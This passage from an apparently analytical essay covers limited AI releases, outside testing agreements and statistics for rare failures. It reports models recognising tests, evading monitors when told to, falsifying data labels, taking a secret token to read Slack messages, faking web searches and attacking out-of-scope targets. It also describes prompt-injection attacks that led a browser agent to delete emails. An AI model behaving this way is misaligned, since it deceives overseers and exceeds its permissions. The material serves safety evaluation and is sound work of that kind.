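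The model can also change. In 2025, METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. Developers keep adjusting a model and its safeguards during the limited stage, as they should if early users are finding problems. Each adjustment makes the last test a little less relevant. Testers need the new version to check whether a fix worked, and they need the old one for a while so that someone else can repeat the test that found the fault.

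Test results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. AISI expected Mythos Preview to get further in AISI's simulations with more computing power than the tests allowed, and later showed that raising the limit on computing power changes what a model appears able to do. A retest should therefore use both the original limit, for comparison, and a higher one.

Findings that arrive after wide release can still lead to repairs, but they come too late to prevent that release. AISI's Astra report came out 25 days after launch. OpenAI may have had the results much earlier, and probably had at least some of them, but customers deciding whether to let Astra work on their software did not have the full report until then. A tester can reduce the problem by sending the developer short interim results and publishing the details later.

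The hardest failure to observe is a tester softening a report for fear of losing access. Any organisation whose work depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it. The EU code forbids retaliation, but a company that invites a different tester next time has not obviously retaliated.

Contracts can make this worse. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers may use their work in research publications, but must first submit it for written approval. The excerpts treat everything a tester discovers using a "non-public model" as confidential, and define such models to include any version that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date. A model that only approved companies can use seems to meet that definition, as does an early version that OpenAI never releases, even after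 a later version becomes public.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical-minded groups, including METR and Apollo, have published after such a review. It also deserves credit for publishing excerpts of its terms, though these are illustrative and a government institute may have negotiated different terms. But OpenAI's right to approve publications also lets it refuse them, and the excerpts contain no deadline for deciding.

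### The September pledges

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised outsiders much closer access. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training, not only before launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two statements. The later one named no partner, start date or terms of access. OpenAI said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, as it had done before.

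OpenAI was in talks with groups including two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Both had already investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In the week before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay at least $1 billion over five years. Naming a firm and a sum made its pledge easier to check than OpenAI's, but Constantin's account describes a plan and reports no completed assessment. On 22 September, OpenAI was still looking for evaluators. The results that appeared over the next few weeks, on Astra and on the July incident, came from AISI, a government body outside both companies.

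Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of having too little time to test. If they see a model during training, they can build their tests before the model is finished and run the same tests before launch, during the limited stage and after wide release. METR had only three weeks with GPT-5, and a team that had followed the model for six months would not have had to start from scratch.

Evaluators who work inside a company also risk losing some independence. They will hear about problems sooner, but will find it harder to write that the developers they share an office with are wrong. Altman's promise of the right to publish matters more than the office space. OpenAI can show that it has kept the promise by releasing the publication terms, and later by letting an embedded evaluator publish something OpenAI would rather have kept quiet.

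### Who pays

Outside testing needs computing power and people whom AI companies also want to hire. Free access under the EU code does not pay for the testers' salaries or for building a simulated network.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or credits, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. A fixed payment removes the most direct financial incentive to report favorable results, but a tester may still hope for another contract, and the developer decides who gets it.

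Anthropic pays Accenture an average of at least $200 million a year. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in January it bought Faculty, the London firm leading the evaluation work. Constantin contrasts this arrangement with European product testing, where the assessor has no commercial stake in what it assesses. A large consultancy could probably survive losing the contract, while a small non-profit might not, but the consultancy has more business with Anthropic to protect.

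Anthropic wrote that funding for outside testing should come from a shared pool or from governments, and that it was paying for the testing directly because neither source existed yet. With a pool, each developer would pay according to its size, and a separate body would choose the testers. No developer could then punish a harsh report by cancelling the tester's next job, although the industry as a whole might still press for a smaller budget.

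Public money already funds AISI. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter said AISI had succeeded in recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because it offered unusually high pay for a government body and actively head-hunted. They thought the EU's own AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. Governments have their own interests as customers and hosts of these companies, so a publicly funded tester also needs protection from ministers who want favourable results.

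Somebody must also judge whether testers are competent. The policy organisation interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit them and oversee their independence. Accreditation would make it harder for a company to pick an undemanding tester, but small groups would have to be able to meet the standards, since standards designed for large consultancies would exclude some of the people who know most about the models.

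### The core of a testing agreement

A short agreement could prevent many of these failures. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to 50 companies on 1 March and to the public no earlier than 1 May. Its agreement with a tester might include the following terms:

1. The tester will measure whether the model can complete a simulated network attack with its classifiers off, whether hidden instructions can make it send files, and how often its safeguards miss requests they should block.
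2. The tester gets access on 18 January, gives the developer interim results by 22 February, and delivers full results by 15 April.
3. Access continues until six months after wide release. It covers the version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, the reasoning text of both, and monthly totals of blocked requests, confirmed misuse and incidents.
4. The developer tells the tester before changing the model, its safeguards or its tools, and keeps the old version available for 60 days. The tester decides which tests to repeat.
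5. The tester may publish without approval. It sends the developer a draft ten business days earlier, and the developer may correct errors and ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker. If they disagree, a reviewer whom both accepted at the start decides within five days.
6. If the model completes the network attack in more than 2 of 20 attempts, the developer admits no new users until it has made changes and the tester has repeated the test. The developer answers every other finding in public within 15 business days, with either a change or a reason for making none.
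7. The developer pays the whole fee in advance. It can end access early only for a breach of security or of this agreement, and only if the reviewer agrees.
8. The tester runs attacks without open internet access unless both sides have approved an exception and the controls for it. If the model reaches a real system anyway, the tester tells the owner within 24 hours.

The developer will probably object most to the sixth term, because a threshold chosen in January may look foolish in April and the tester may have made a mistake. A bad result therefore leads to a pause and another test instead of a permanent ban. But if the developer sees the result before deciding what counts as bad, it will be under pressure to call that result acceptable.

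OpenAI has set a precedent for answering outside findings in public. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining the models. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so outsiders could judge its reasons as well as its results.

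The fifth term gives the developer less power than OpenAI's published terms, and it is stricter about time than the EU code. Ten days may be too short when a flaw takes a month to repair. The reviewer could extend the delay for the dangerous details while the tester publishes the rest, including the fact that a serious problem exists. A bank deciding whether to connect the model to its customers' accounts can use that information without knowing how the attack works.

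Keeping old versions running costs money and ties up computers that could serve customers. A developer could reasonably keep running only the versions in which a tester has found something serious. This is hardly a problem for models with downloadable weights, because a tester who has saved a copy can repeat the test years later without asking anyone.

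## Working out what a limited trial can show

Often the only evidence from early users is that several weeks passed and nothing went wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks they did, how similar the tasks were, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its tasks. A failure here is something the company defined before the trial, such as an agent deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. Each task goes well with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

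1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model fails once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. With 10,000 tasks the chance is 63%, and with 30,000 it is 95%.

The same formula also works backwards. After n tasks without a failure, the company can find the highest failure rate p that would still give at least a 5% chance of such a run by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to.

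Suppose 50 organisations each run 200 tasks a day for 13 days, and none of the 130,000 tasks fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/130,000, or about 2.3 in 100,000. If the public then runs 100 million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 2,300 failures daily. The trial can't rule this out, though the true number could be zero.

To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million tasks without a failure, which would take the same 50 organisations 82 years. Testing for 13 days without a failure is enough if the failure is a badly formatted spreadsheet, because a company can tolerate 2,300 of those a day, but it is far too short if the failure is a deleted customer database.

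### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation assumes that the company hears about every failure. If monitoring and user reports catch only a share s of them, the trial bounds only the failures that are noticed, and the bound on all failures rises to 3/(ns). In the example, catching half of the failures would double the bound to 4.6 in 100,000. Catching a tenth would raise it to 23 in 100,000, or 23,000 failures a day after wide release.

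Drug-safety researchers have the same problem, because doctors and patients don't report every side effect. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes a check in which researchers multiply the number of observed cases by up to 10. This doesn't help when a trial observes no cases, because the result is still zero, but including s in the bound does.

When researchers claim that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough their detection methods were, and how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI company could measure the thoroughness of its own detection. For example, its staff could make an agent leak dummy files 200 times from test accounts and count how often the monitoring flagged it.

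That estimate would hold only for failures like the planted ones. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. For failures that a model hides successfully, s is zero, so no number of clean tasks can put an upper bound on how often they happen.

### Why 130,000 tasks may count as 4,800

Tasks from the same organisation are rarely independent. An insurer might run the same kind of claim through the model 2,600 times, and if the model copes with the first hundred it will probably cope with the rest. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, written ρ, that is 0 when tasks in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 when they all turn out the same way. With m tasks in each group, they divide the sample by the "design effect":

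1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the example, each organisation runs 2,600 tasks. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 2,599 × 0.01, or about 27. The 130,000 tasks are then equivalent to about 4,800 independent tasks, and the bound rises to about 6 in 10,000.

| Assumption about the 130,000 clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day in 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the company notices every failure | 2.3 in 100,000 | 2,300 |
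| Independent, and it notices half | 4.6 in 100,000 | 4,600 |
| Independent, and it notices a tenth | 23 in 100,000 | 23,000 |
| Correlation of 0.01, and it notices every failure | 62 in 100,000 | 62,000 |

The last row is rough because the design effect describes how much an average varies, and it fits a sample with no failures less well. A statistical model that gives each organisation its own failure rate, with the same correlation, gives a bound closer to 2 in 10,000, which is still about eight times the figure for independent tasks. The company also can't estimate ρ from a trial in which nothing failed, so it must use a value estimated from minor errors or from an earlier AI model. At worst, a flaw might depend entirely on how an organisation has set up its systems. The trial would then provide only 50 observations, and up to 6% of organisations could have the flaw.

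Clustering can have a large effect on ordinary AI tests too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the uncertainty of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error three times as wide. That corresponds to a design effect of about nine, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, the margin grew by only 10%.

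Running the trial for longer helps little, because with 50 organisations and a correlation of 0.01, the effective sample can never exceed 5,000 tasks. If 500 organisations ran 260 tasks each, the same 130,000 tasks would count as about 36,000 independent ones, and the bound would fall to about 8 in 100,000. A company that wants more evidence should therefore add organisations, although each one also adds people who might leak access.

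### What more tasks cannot fix

Vetted users don't attack the model. Suppose that the public runs 100 million tasks a day, that one in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse, and that the safeguards miss one attempt in 100. Misuse would then get past the safeguards 1,000 times a day. A trial without attackers would record no such cases, whether it covered 130,000 tasks or 130 million.

Early users also ask for different things than the public will. If 1,300 of the 130,000 tasks were medical questions, the bound for medical questions is 3/1,300, or about 1 in 430. If a tenth of the public's tasks are medical, there could be as many as 23,000 medical failures a day, ten times the figure the company calculated for all tasks together. A company can correct for this difference if it knows roughly what the public will ask and the trial included some tasks of each kind. It can't do so for medical questions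 if no early user asked one.

Slow harms need time, and 13 days of use provide no evidence about the second month, however many people take part.

The model or its safeguards may also change during the trial. If the company adjusts a classifier after ten days, only the data from the last three days apply to the version it means to release. The 30,000 tasks from those days give a bound of 1 in 10,000, more than four times the original. The company could count all 13 days by arguing that the change can't have made this failure more likely, but that argument rests on a judgement about the change, not on the trial data.

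Failure rates may drift even without an announced change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from adjustments OpenAI made during deployment, so a low failure rate over a fortnight may partly reflect when it was measured.

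### Why the company needs a rule before it looks

A company in a hurry will check its results often and be tempted to widen access as soon as they look good. Doing so weakens the evidence even if every calculation is right.

Suppose the company will widen access once it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2.3 in 100,000. It could do so after no failures in 130,000 tasks, one in about 206,000, or two in about 273,000. If the true rate is exactly 2.3 in 100,000, the model has a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. But if the company starts with the first test and extends the trial to the next whenever the model doesn't pass, the model has about a 9% chance of passing at some point. Further extensions would raise that chance again.

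The company can correct for this by deciding beforehand how many times it will look at the data and applying a stricter standard each time. If it divides its 5% error allowance equally among three looks, the first requires about 178,000 tasks without a failure instead of 130,000.

Repairs create a similar problem. A company can reasonably restart the count after fixing a fault, because the earlier tasks tested a different version. But if the repairs do nothing and the company restarts after every failure, a model at the limit has a 23% chance of completing at least one clean run of 130,000 tasks in five attempts. The rule should cap the number of restarts. It should also define failure precisely in advance, because someone can nearly always argue afterwards that a deleted file was the user's mistake.

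The company should still look for problems just as often and act on a serious failure as soon as it sees one. It needs the rule only when deciding whether to widen access.

### What real use adds

Despite these limits, counting early users' tasks can show a company things that more tests would miss. People use models in ways that testers don't think of, as Microsoft learned when people chatted with Bing for entertainment. Models also misbehave in ways that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-5.1, for example, began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

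Another reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge which came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Spotting a test when asked doesn't mean the model was thinking about it at the time. But in 27% of tests of whether it would scheme against its developers, the model wrote in its working notes that someone was evaluating its alignment. It did so in about 1 in 5,600 real conversations.

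That matters if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception, according to OpenAI's system card. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's notes showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples, and in 51% when it reasoned for longest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

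Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated cyber exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the environment was fake, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do on a live network. AISI was running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

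Early users' work is real, so it should avoid most, though perhaps not all, of this problem. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were largely school assignments and attempts to see what the model could do. Early users of a restricted model will probably also spend the first few days trying it out.

### Extrapolating from a small sample

A company can learn more from the same number of prompts if it sends each one many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses at first may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 tries at each request, 74% had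 done so at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test that took one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to predict what will happen at a larger scale. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, take the ten most likely to do so, and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many behaviours, the highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers can extend the line to a much larger number of prompts.

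For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-10^6 chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has about a 1-in-460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A company that had tried each of its 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen any such instructions.

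Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method can be used to predict a failure before anyone has seen it, whereas the rule of three provides only an upper limit. The method also overestimated the risk more often than it underestimated it, with underestimates 34% of the time.

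The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same mix as the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting the sample from a small beta test, which a limited release could provide, but they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model or users whose habits change. A forecast based on early users' prompts would therefore have the same gap as a count of their failures. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the sample size. If the 50 organisations' 130,000 tasks were the sample, public use would pass that point on the second day.

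Sending every prompt thousands of times is expensive. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy, so an answer that the copy is 1,000 times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An outside tester would need AL3, the deepest level of access, to do this. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer to the same request by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one phrasing is weak evidence that another is safe.

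### Replaying past work with a new model

A company with an older model on sale can also find out how a new one would have handled requests that users sent to the older one. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last replies, had the new model write replacements, and used a third model to check them for misbehaviour. This exposes nobody outside the company to the new model.

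In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predictions of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur in real use were typically off by a factor of 1.5 over several GPT-5 releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates. Where the actual rate of some kind of prohibited content had changed by at least half, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

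But for GPT-5.4 the replays did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, which turned out to be 21 times as common as expected. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Changes in what users asked for mattered much less, and would have put predictions off by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

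This is modestly good news for limited trials, since it suggests that rates of common misbehaviour don't depend very strongly on exactly who is asking. But the evidence comes from one chat service moving between similar models, and moving from vetted engineers to the general public is a bigger change.

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models in Codex. Another AI model imitated the tools, so Astra couldn't damage anything real. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies, and 73 of Sol's, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked why he was getting duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra improved on Sol in most respects, but the monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials.

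The monitor never flagged either model for behaviour at the highest severity level, where a model acts as part of a broader misaligned plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of this behaviour, assuming the monitor would have caught every case.

Astra's 34 flags come to about 6 in 10,000 tasks. At that rate, the 50 organisations in the earlier example would have seen about 80 such failures in 130,000 tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from outside customers' work, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Still, a company that reported no failures from a similar model doing similar work should first suspect that its monitoring missed them.

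Replaying tasks makes models less likely to recognise a test, but they sometimes still do. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ordinary chats as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Coding tasks were harder to imitate, and Astra's notes showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring as long as Astra writes down its suspicions, which is less certain than it was with earlier models.

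OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million tasks a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would still happen nearly 500 times a day. Replay also depends on what people asked an older model to do. If a new model can run a company's accounts unsupervised for a week, there may be no old conversations in which anyone asked for that. Extrapolation can estimate rarer failures but has the same problem with new uses. A limited release can supply those new requests, which the company can then replay or use for forecasts.

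A limited release can also test the company's forecasts of how often a model will fail. Before the first users get access, the company could record its expected rate for each kind of failure, then compare those rates with what its monitoring finds during the limited stage. If calculator hacking is 21 times as common as predicted when 50 organisations use the model, the company has good reason to doubt its other predictions before it relies on them for a public release.

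Outsiders can't easily check this work, because OpenAI and its competitors generally can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their replays with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside tester could accept the larger error for ordinary chat, but nobody has shown that old public chats can predict how an agent with access to a company's files will behave.

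## What past limited releases found

Companies have run limited releases since 2019, and several have published what they learned. Asking the same four questions about each programme makes these reports easier to compare:

- What did people find?
- Who found it: early users, outside testers or the developer?
- Could the developer have found it by testing before it let anyone else use the model?
- Did the finding change the release?

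The fourth question needs care because developers improve their models all the time and may present work they had already planned as a lesson from early users. The evidence is better if the developer delayed a launch, held back a feature or reversed a rule, and named the finding that led to the decision.

### Few signs of misuse in GPT-2 and DALL·E 2

While OpenAI was publishing GPT-2 in stages, it monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. By November 2019 it had seen people discuss misusing the model, and a few had posted explicit plans, but it had found no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the launch had prompted most of the discussion. They reported that it had died down by May and that the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

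OpenAI could only have learned this by releasing some version of GPT-2. But amateurs are much more likely than spies to plan in public, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring might miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The lack of visible misuse was therefore reassuring mainly about amateurs, who were the least able to do serious harm.

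OpenAI's partners ran more controlled studies. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable results. Readers found the medium-sized model's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest models around 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, credibility rose less between the second-largest and largest models than between the medium and second-largest. Readers who noticed mistakes often excused them because the whole story seemed plausible.

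Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the retrained models produced text that fitted each ideology fairly consistently. Retraining also made the text much harder for GROVER, an existing detector, to recognise as machine-written. But GROVER almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, a moderator would have good reason to be suspicious.

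OpenAI built its own detector, which was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2 model when half the samples were human-written. It would be less useful on a website where machine-written text was rare. If one post in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector misclassified 5% of both human and GPT-2 posts, it would wrongly flag about five human posts for every GPT-2 post it caught.

The partners could have done all these studies with a private copy of the model before OpenAI published any version. Cornell's follow-up suggested that publishing the largest model would add little to what was already public, whereas Middlebury had shown what extremists could do with the weights.

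OpenAI published the largest model anyway. It cited minimal evidence of misuse, helpful applications such as code completion and grammar correction, and what it had learned from its partners. It had said that real misuse would affect when it released models, so stronger evidence of misuse might have caused a delay. But it also accepted that others could replicate the model, so it had little to gain from waiting. The findings probably made OpenAI more comfortable with a decision it would soon have had to make regardless.

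Jang (2022) reports in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that early users had made more than 3 million images with DALL·E 2 by 18 May, about a month into the preview. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. By September, users were making 2 million images a day, which at the same rate would include up to 300 confirmed violations. The true number could have been much higher, because OpenAI had chosen the first users partly for their trustworthiness, and the rate leaves out violations that nobody flagged.

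About 70% of the flags were false alarms, which is useful to know before a system has millions of users. To estimate this rate from test images, OpenAI would have had to guess what artists would ask for. OpenAI said it improved its text filters and adjusted its automatic detection during the first month. By September, OpenAI (2022) had made the filters better at rejecting attempts to produce sexual and violent images.

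The preview's low violation rate is also harder to interpret because OpenAI asked early users not to share realistic images containing faces. Jang thought this rule had limited harm. In June, OpenAI began allowing users to share such images, according to The Decoder (2022). If the rule helped keep violations low in May, the low rate could not show that dropping the rule was safe.

OpenAI presented the low figures and its improved safeguards alongside its decision to admit up to 1,000 people a week, and said it hoped to go faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. This is some evidence that safety findings influenced the pace. But OpenAI credited the introduction of pricing in July with enabling it to bring in more than a million users.

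### Requests that testers had not made

Early users can also tell a developer what they want from a model, which is hard to learn from adversarial testing. In March 2023 OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, to Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people. Be My Eyes built an assistant that described photographs from a user's phone. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people had tried it by early August, and by September it had 16,000 users, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

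OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model made basic mistakes in a trial with Be My Eyes users, sometimes with complete confidence. One user said it had described a menu item that wasn't on the menu. Be My Eyes reported that such errors became less frequent and less severe during the trial, and users noticed that the model got better at reading text. Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on it to read prescriptions, check food for allergens or cross the street.

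OpenAI could have found the false descriptions without any blind users, and its outside red-teamers did find that the model sometimes made factual errors in an authoritative tone. But the red-teamers were looking for risks, and by that standard a model that refuses to say anything about a person's face looks safe, because it can't identify a stranger or guess someone's race. Blind users explained what they would lose if the model refused, and repeatedly asked to know what the people they met looked like and what they themselves looked like in photographs.

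OpenAI responded by designing a way for the Be My Eyes product to describe people's faces without naming them. This is one of the clearest examples of early users changing a release, in this case by showing that a safeguard was too strict. Somebody also had to represent the interests of the people in the photographs, who had not joined the trial and might not want a machine to describe them.

OpenAI ran a separate trial with more than a thousand testers over three months, and analysed a sample of the prompts they sent in July and August. In 20% of the sampled prompts, testers asked for a general explanation or description of an image, such as "who is this?" Some testers asked the model to diagnose medical conditions, recommend treatments or advise them on taking medicines. OpenAI also looked for requests to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

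A tester might easily have thought of all these uses, but could not have known how common they were. A developer can use such figures to decide what to test first. OpenAI said the findings helped it refine its tests, the model and its safeguards. However, the system card gives no figures for medical questions or CAPTCHAs, and doesn't attribute any particular safeguard to this trial.

OpenAI's red-teamers found that early versions of the model made unfounded assumptions about people based on their appearance. OpenAI used examples from their work to train the model to refuse questions such as those about someone's personality type. In its own tests afterwards, the model refused all such requests. Medically trained red-teamers found that the model could answer a question about a scan correctly and then answer the same question wrongly. One danger was that it could confuse left and right, because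 doctors read scans as if the patient were facing them. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical use. An early user who got a confident answer about a scan would probably not have noticed this fault.

DALL·E 2's early users also helped OpenAI with a problem it already knew about. They flagged biased images, which helped OpenAI shape and test a new technique, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique made the system produce a wider range of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. In OpenAI's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI could have tried such prompts before the preview, but the early users showed which results bothered people enough to report them.

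### Attacks on Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, after testing it thoroughly, Anthropic offered its browser agent Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The agent could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms using accounts its user had already logged in to, so the main danger was prompt injection. In one of the tests before release, an email claimed that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

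Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The new defences reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic also tried four types of attack that work only in a browser, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title or in form fields that people can't see. The defences reduced the success rate of those attacks from 35.7% to zero.

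Anthropic published these figures when it announced the pilot, so they come from its own earlier testing, though they are sometimes mistaken for the pilot's results. About one attack in nine still worked in that testing, which Anthropic ran in an experimental mode that let Claude do most things without asking permission. By default, users had to approve risky actions such as buying something or sharing personal data, which should have protected them from some of the attacks. Anthropic also blocked financial sites and advised users to avoid sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information.

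Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He was surely right about an agent acting alone in someone's email, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of people and needs only some of the attempts to work. The case was stronger for a pilot limited to 1,000 users, with sensitive sites blocked and a person approving risky actions, although it relied on people reading what they approved.

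Anthropic said it wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before making the agent more widely available. It opened the agent to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. In 2026 it declared the agent generally available on every paid plan and let Claude approve its own actions by default, with a classifier checking each one first.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against three newer models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. The test had become too easy, so Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The new results count only attacks that reached the model, because Claude sometimes never opens the page containing the hidden instructions.

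| Model and defences, on the newer test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strongest safeguards available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, current safeguards | 0% |
| Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |

Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and judged them all low severity. The 0.3% is not directly comparable with the 11.2% from August 2025 because the tests differ. Within the newer test, most of the improvement before the current safeguards came from the model itself.

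The second row of the table shows that when Anthropic widened access in November 2025, its best safeguards blocked hardly any of the attacks in what later became its standard test. About one in six of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 would still have succeeded. Anthropic could not have run that test in November if the attacks did not yet exist, and its users still had to approve risky actions. Even so, Anthropic decided to widen access after three months of the pilot with weaker protection than its tests at the time could show.

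The pilot may have helped Anthropic improve its defences. Anthropic trains its models on a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, from outside red-teamers and from monitoring of real use. The general-availability announcement doesn't say how many came from each source, so a reader can't tell from it how many new attacks, if any, the 1,000 users contributed.

There is reason to expect few attacks during Anthropic's pilot, because criminals had little incentive to target a browser agent with only 1,000 users and would have had trouble getting access to practise on it. After wide release, a criminal can subscribe, try attacks on his own account until one works, and then use that one on everyone else. A small pilot is better suited to finding out which actions people want to approve or how often the agent misreads a form, and Anthropic probably learned more about attacks from the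 red-teamers.

### Successful use as evidence

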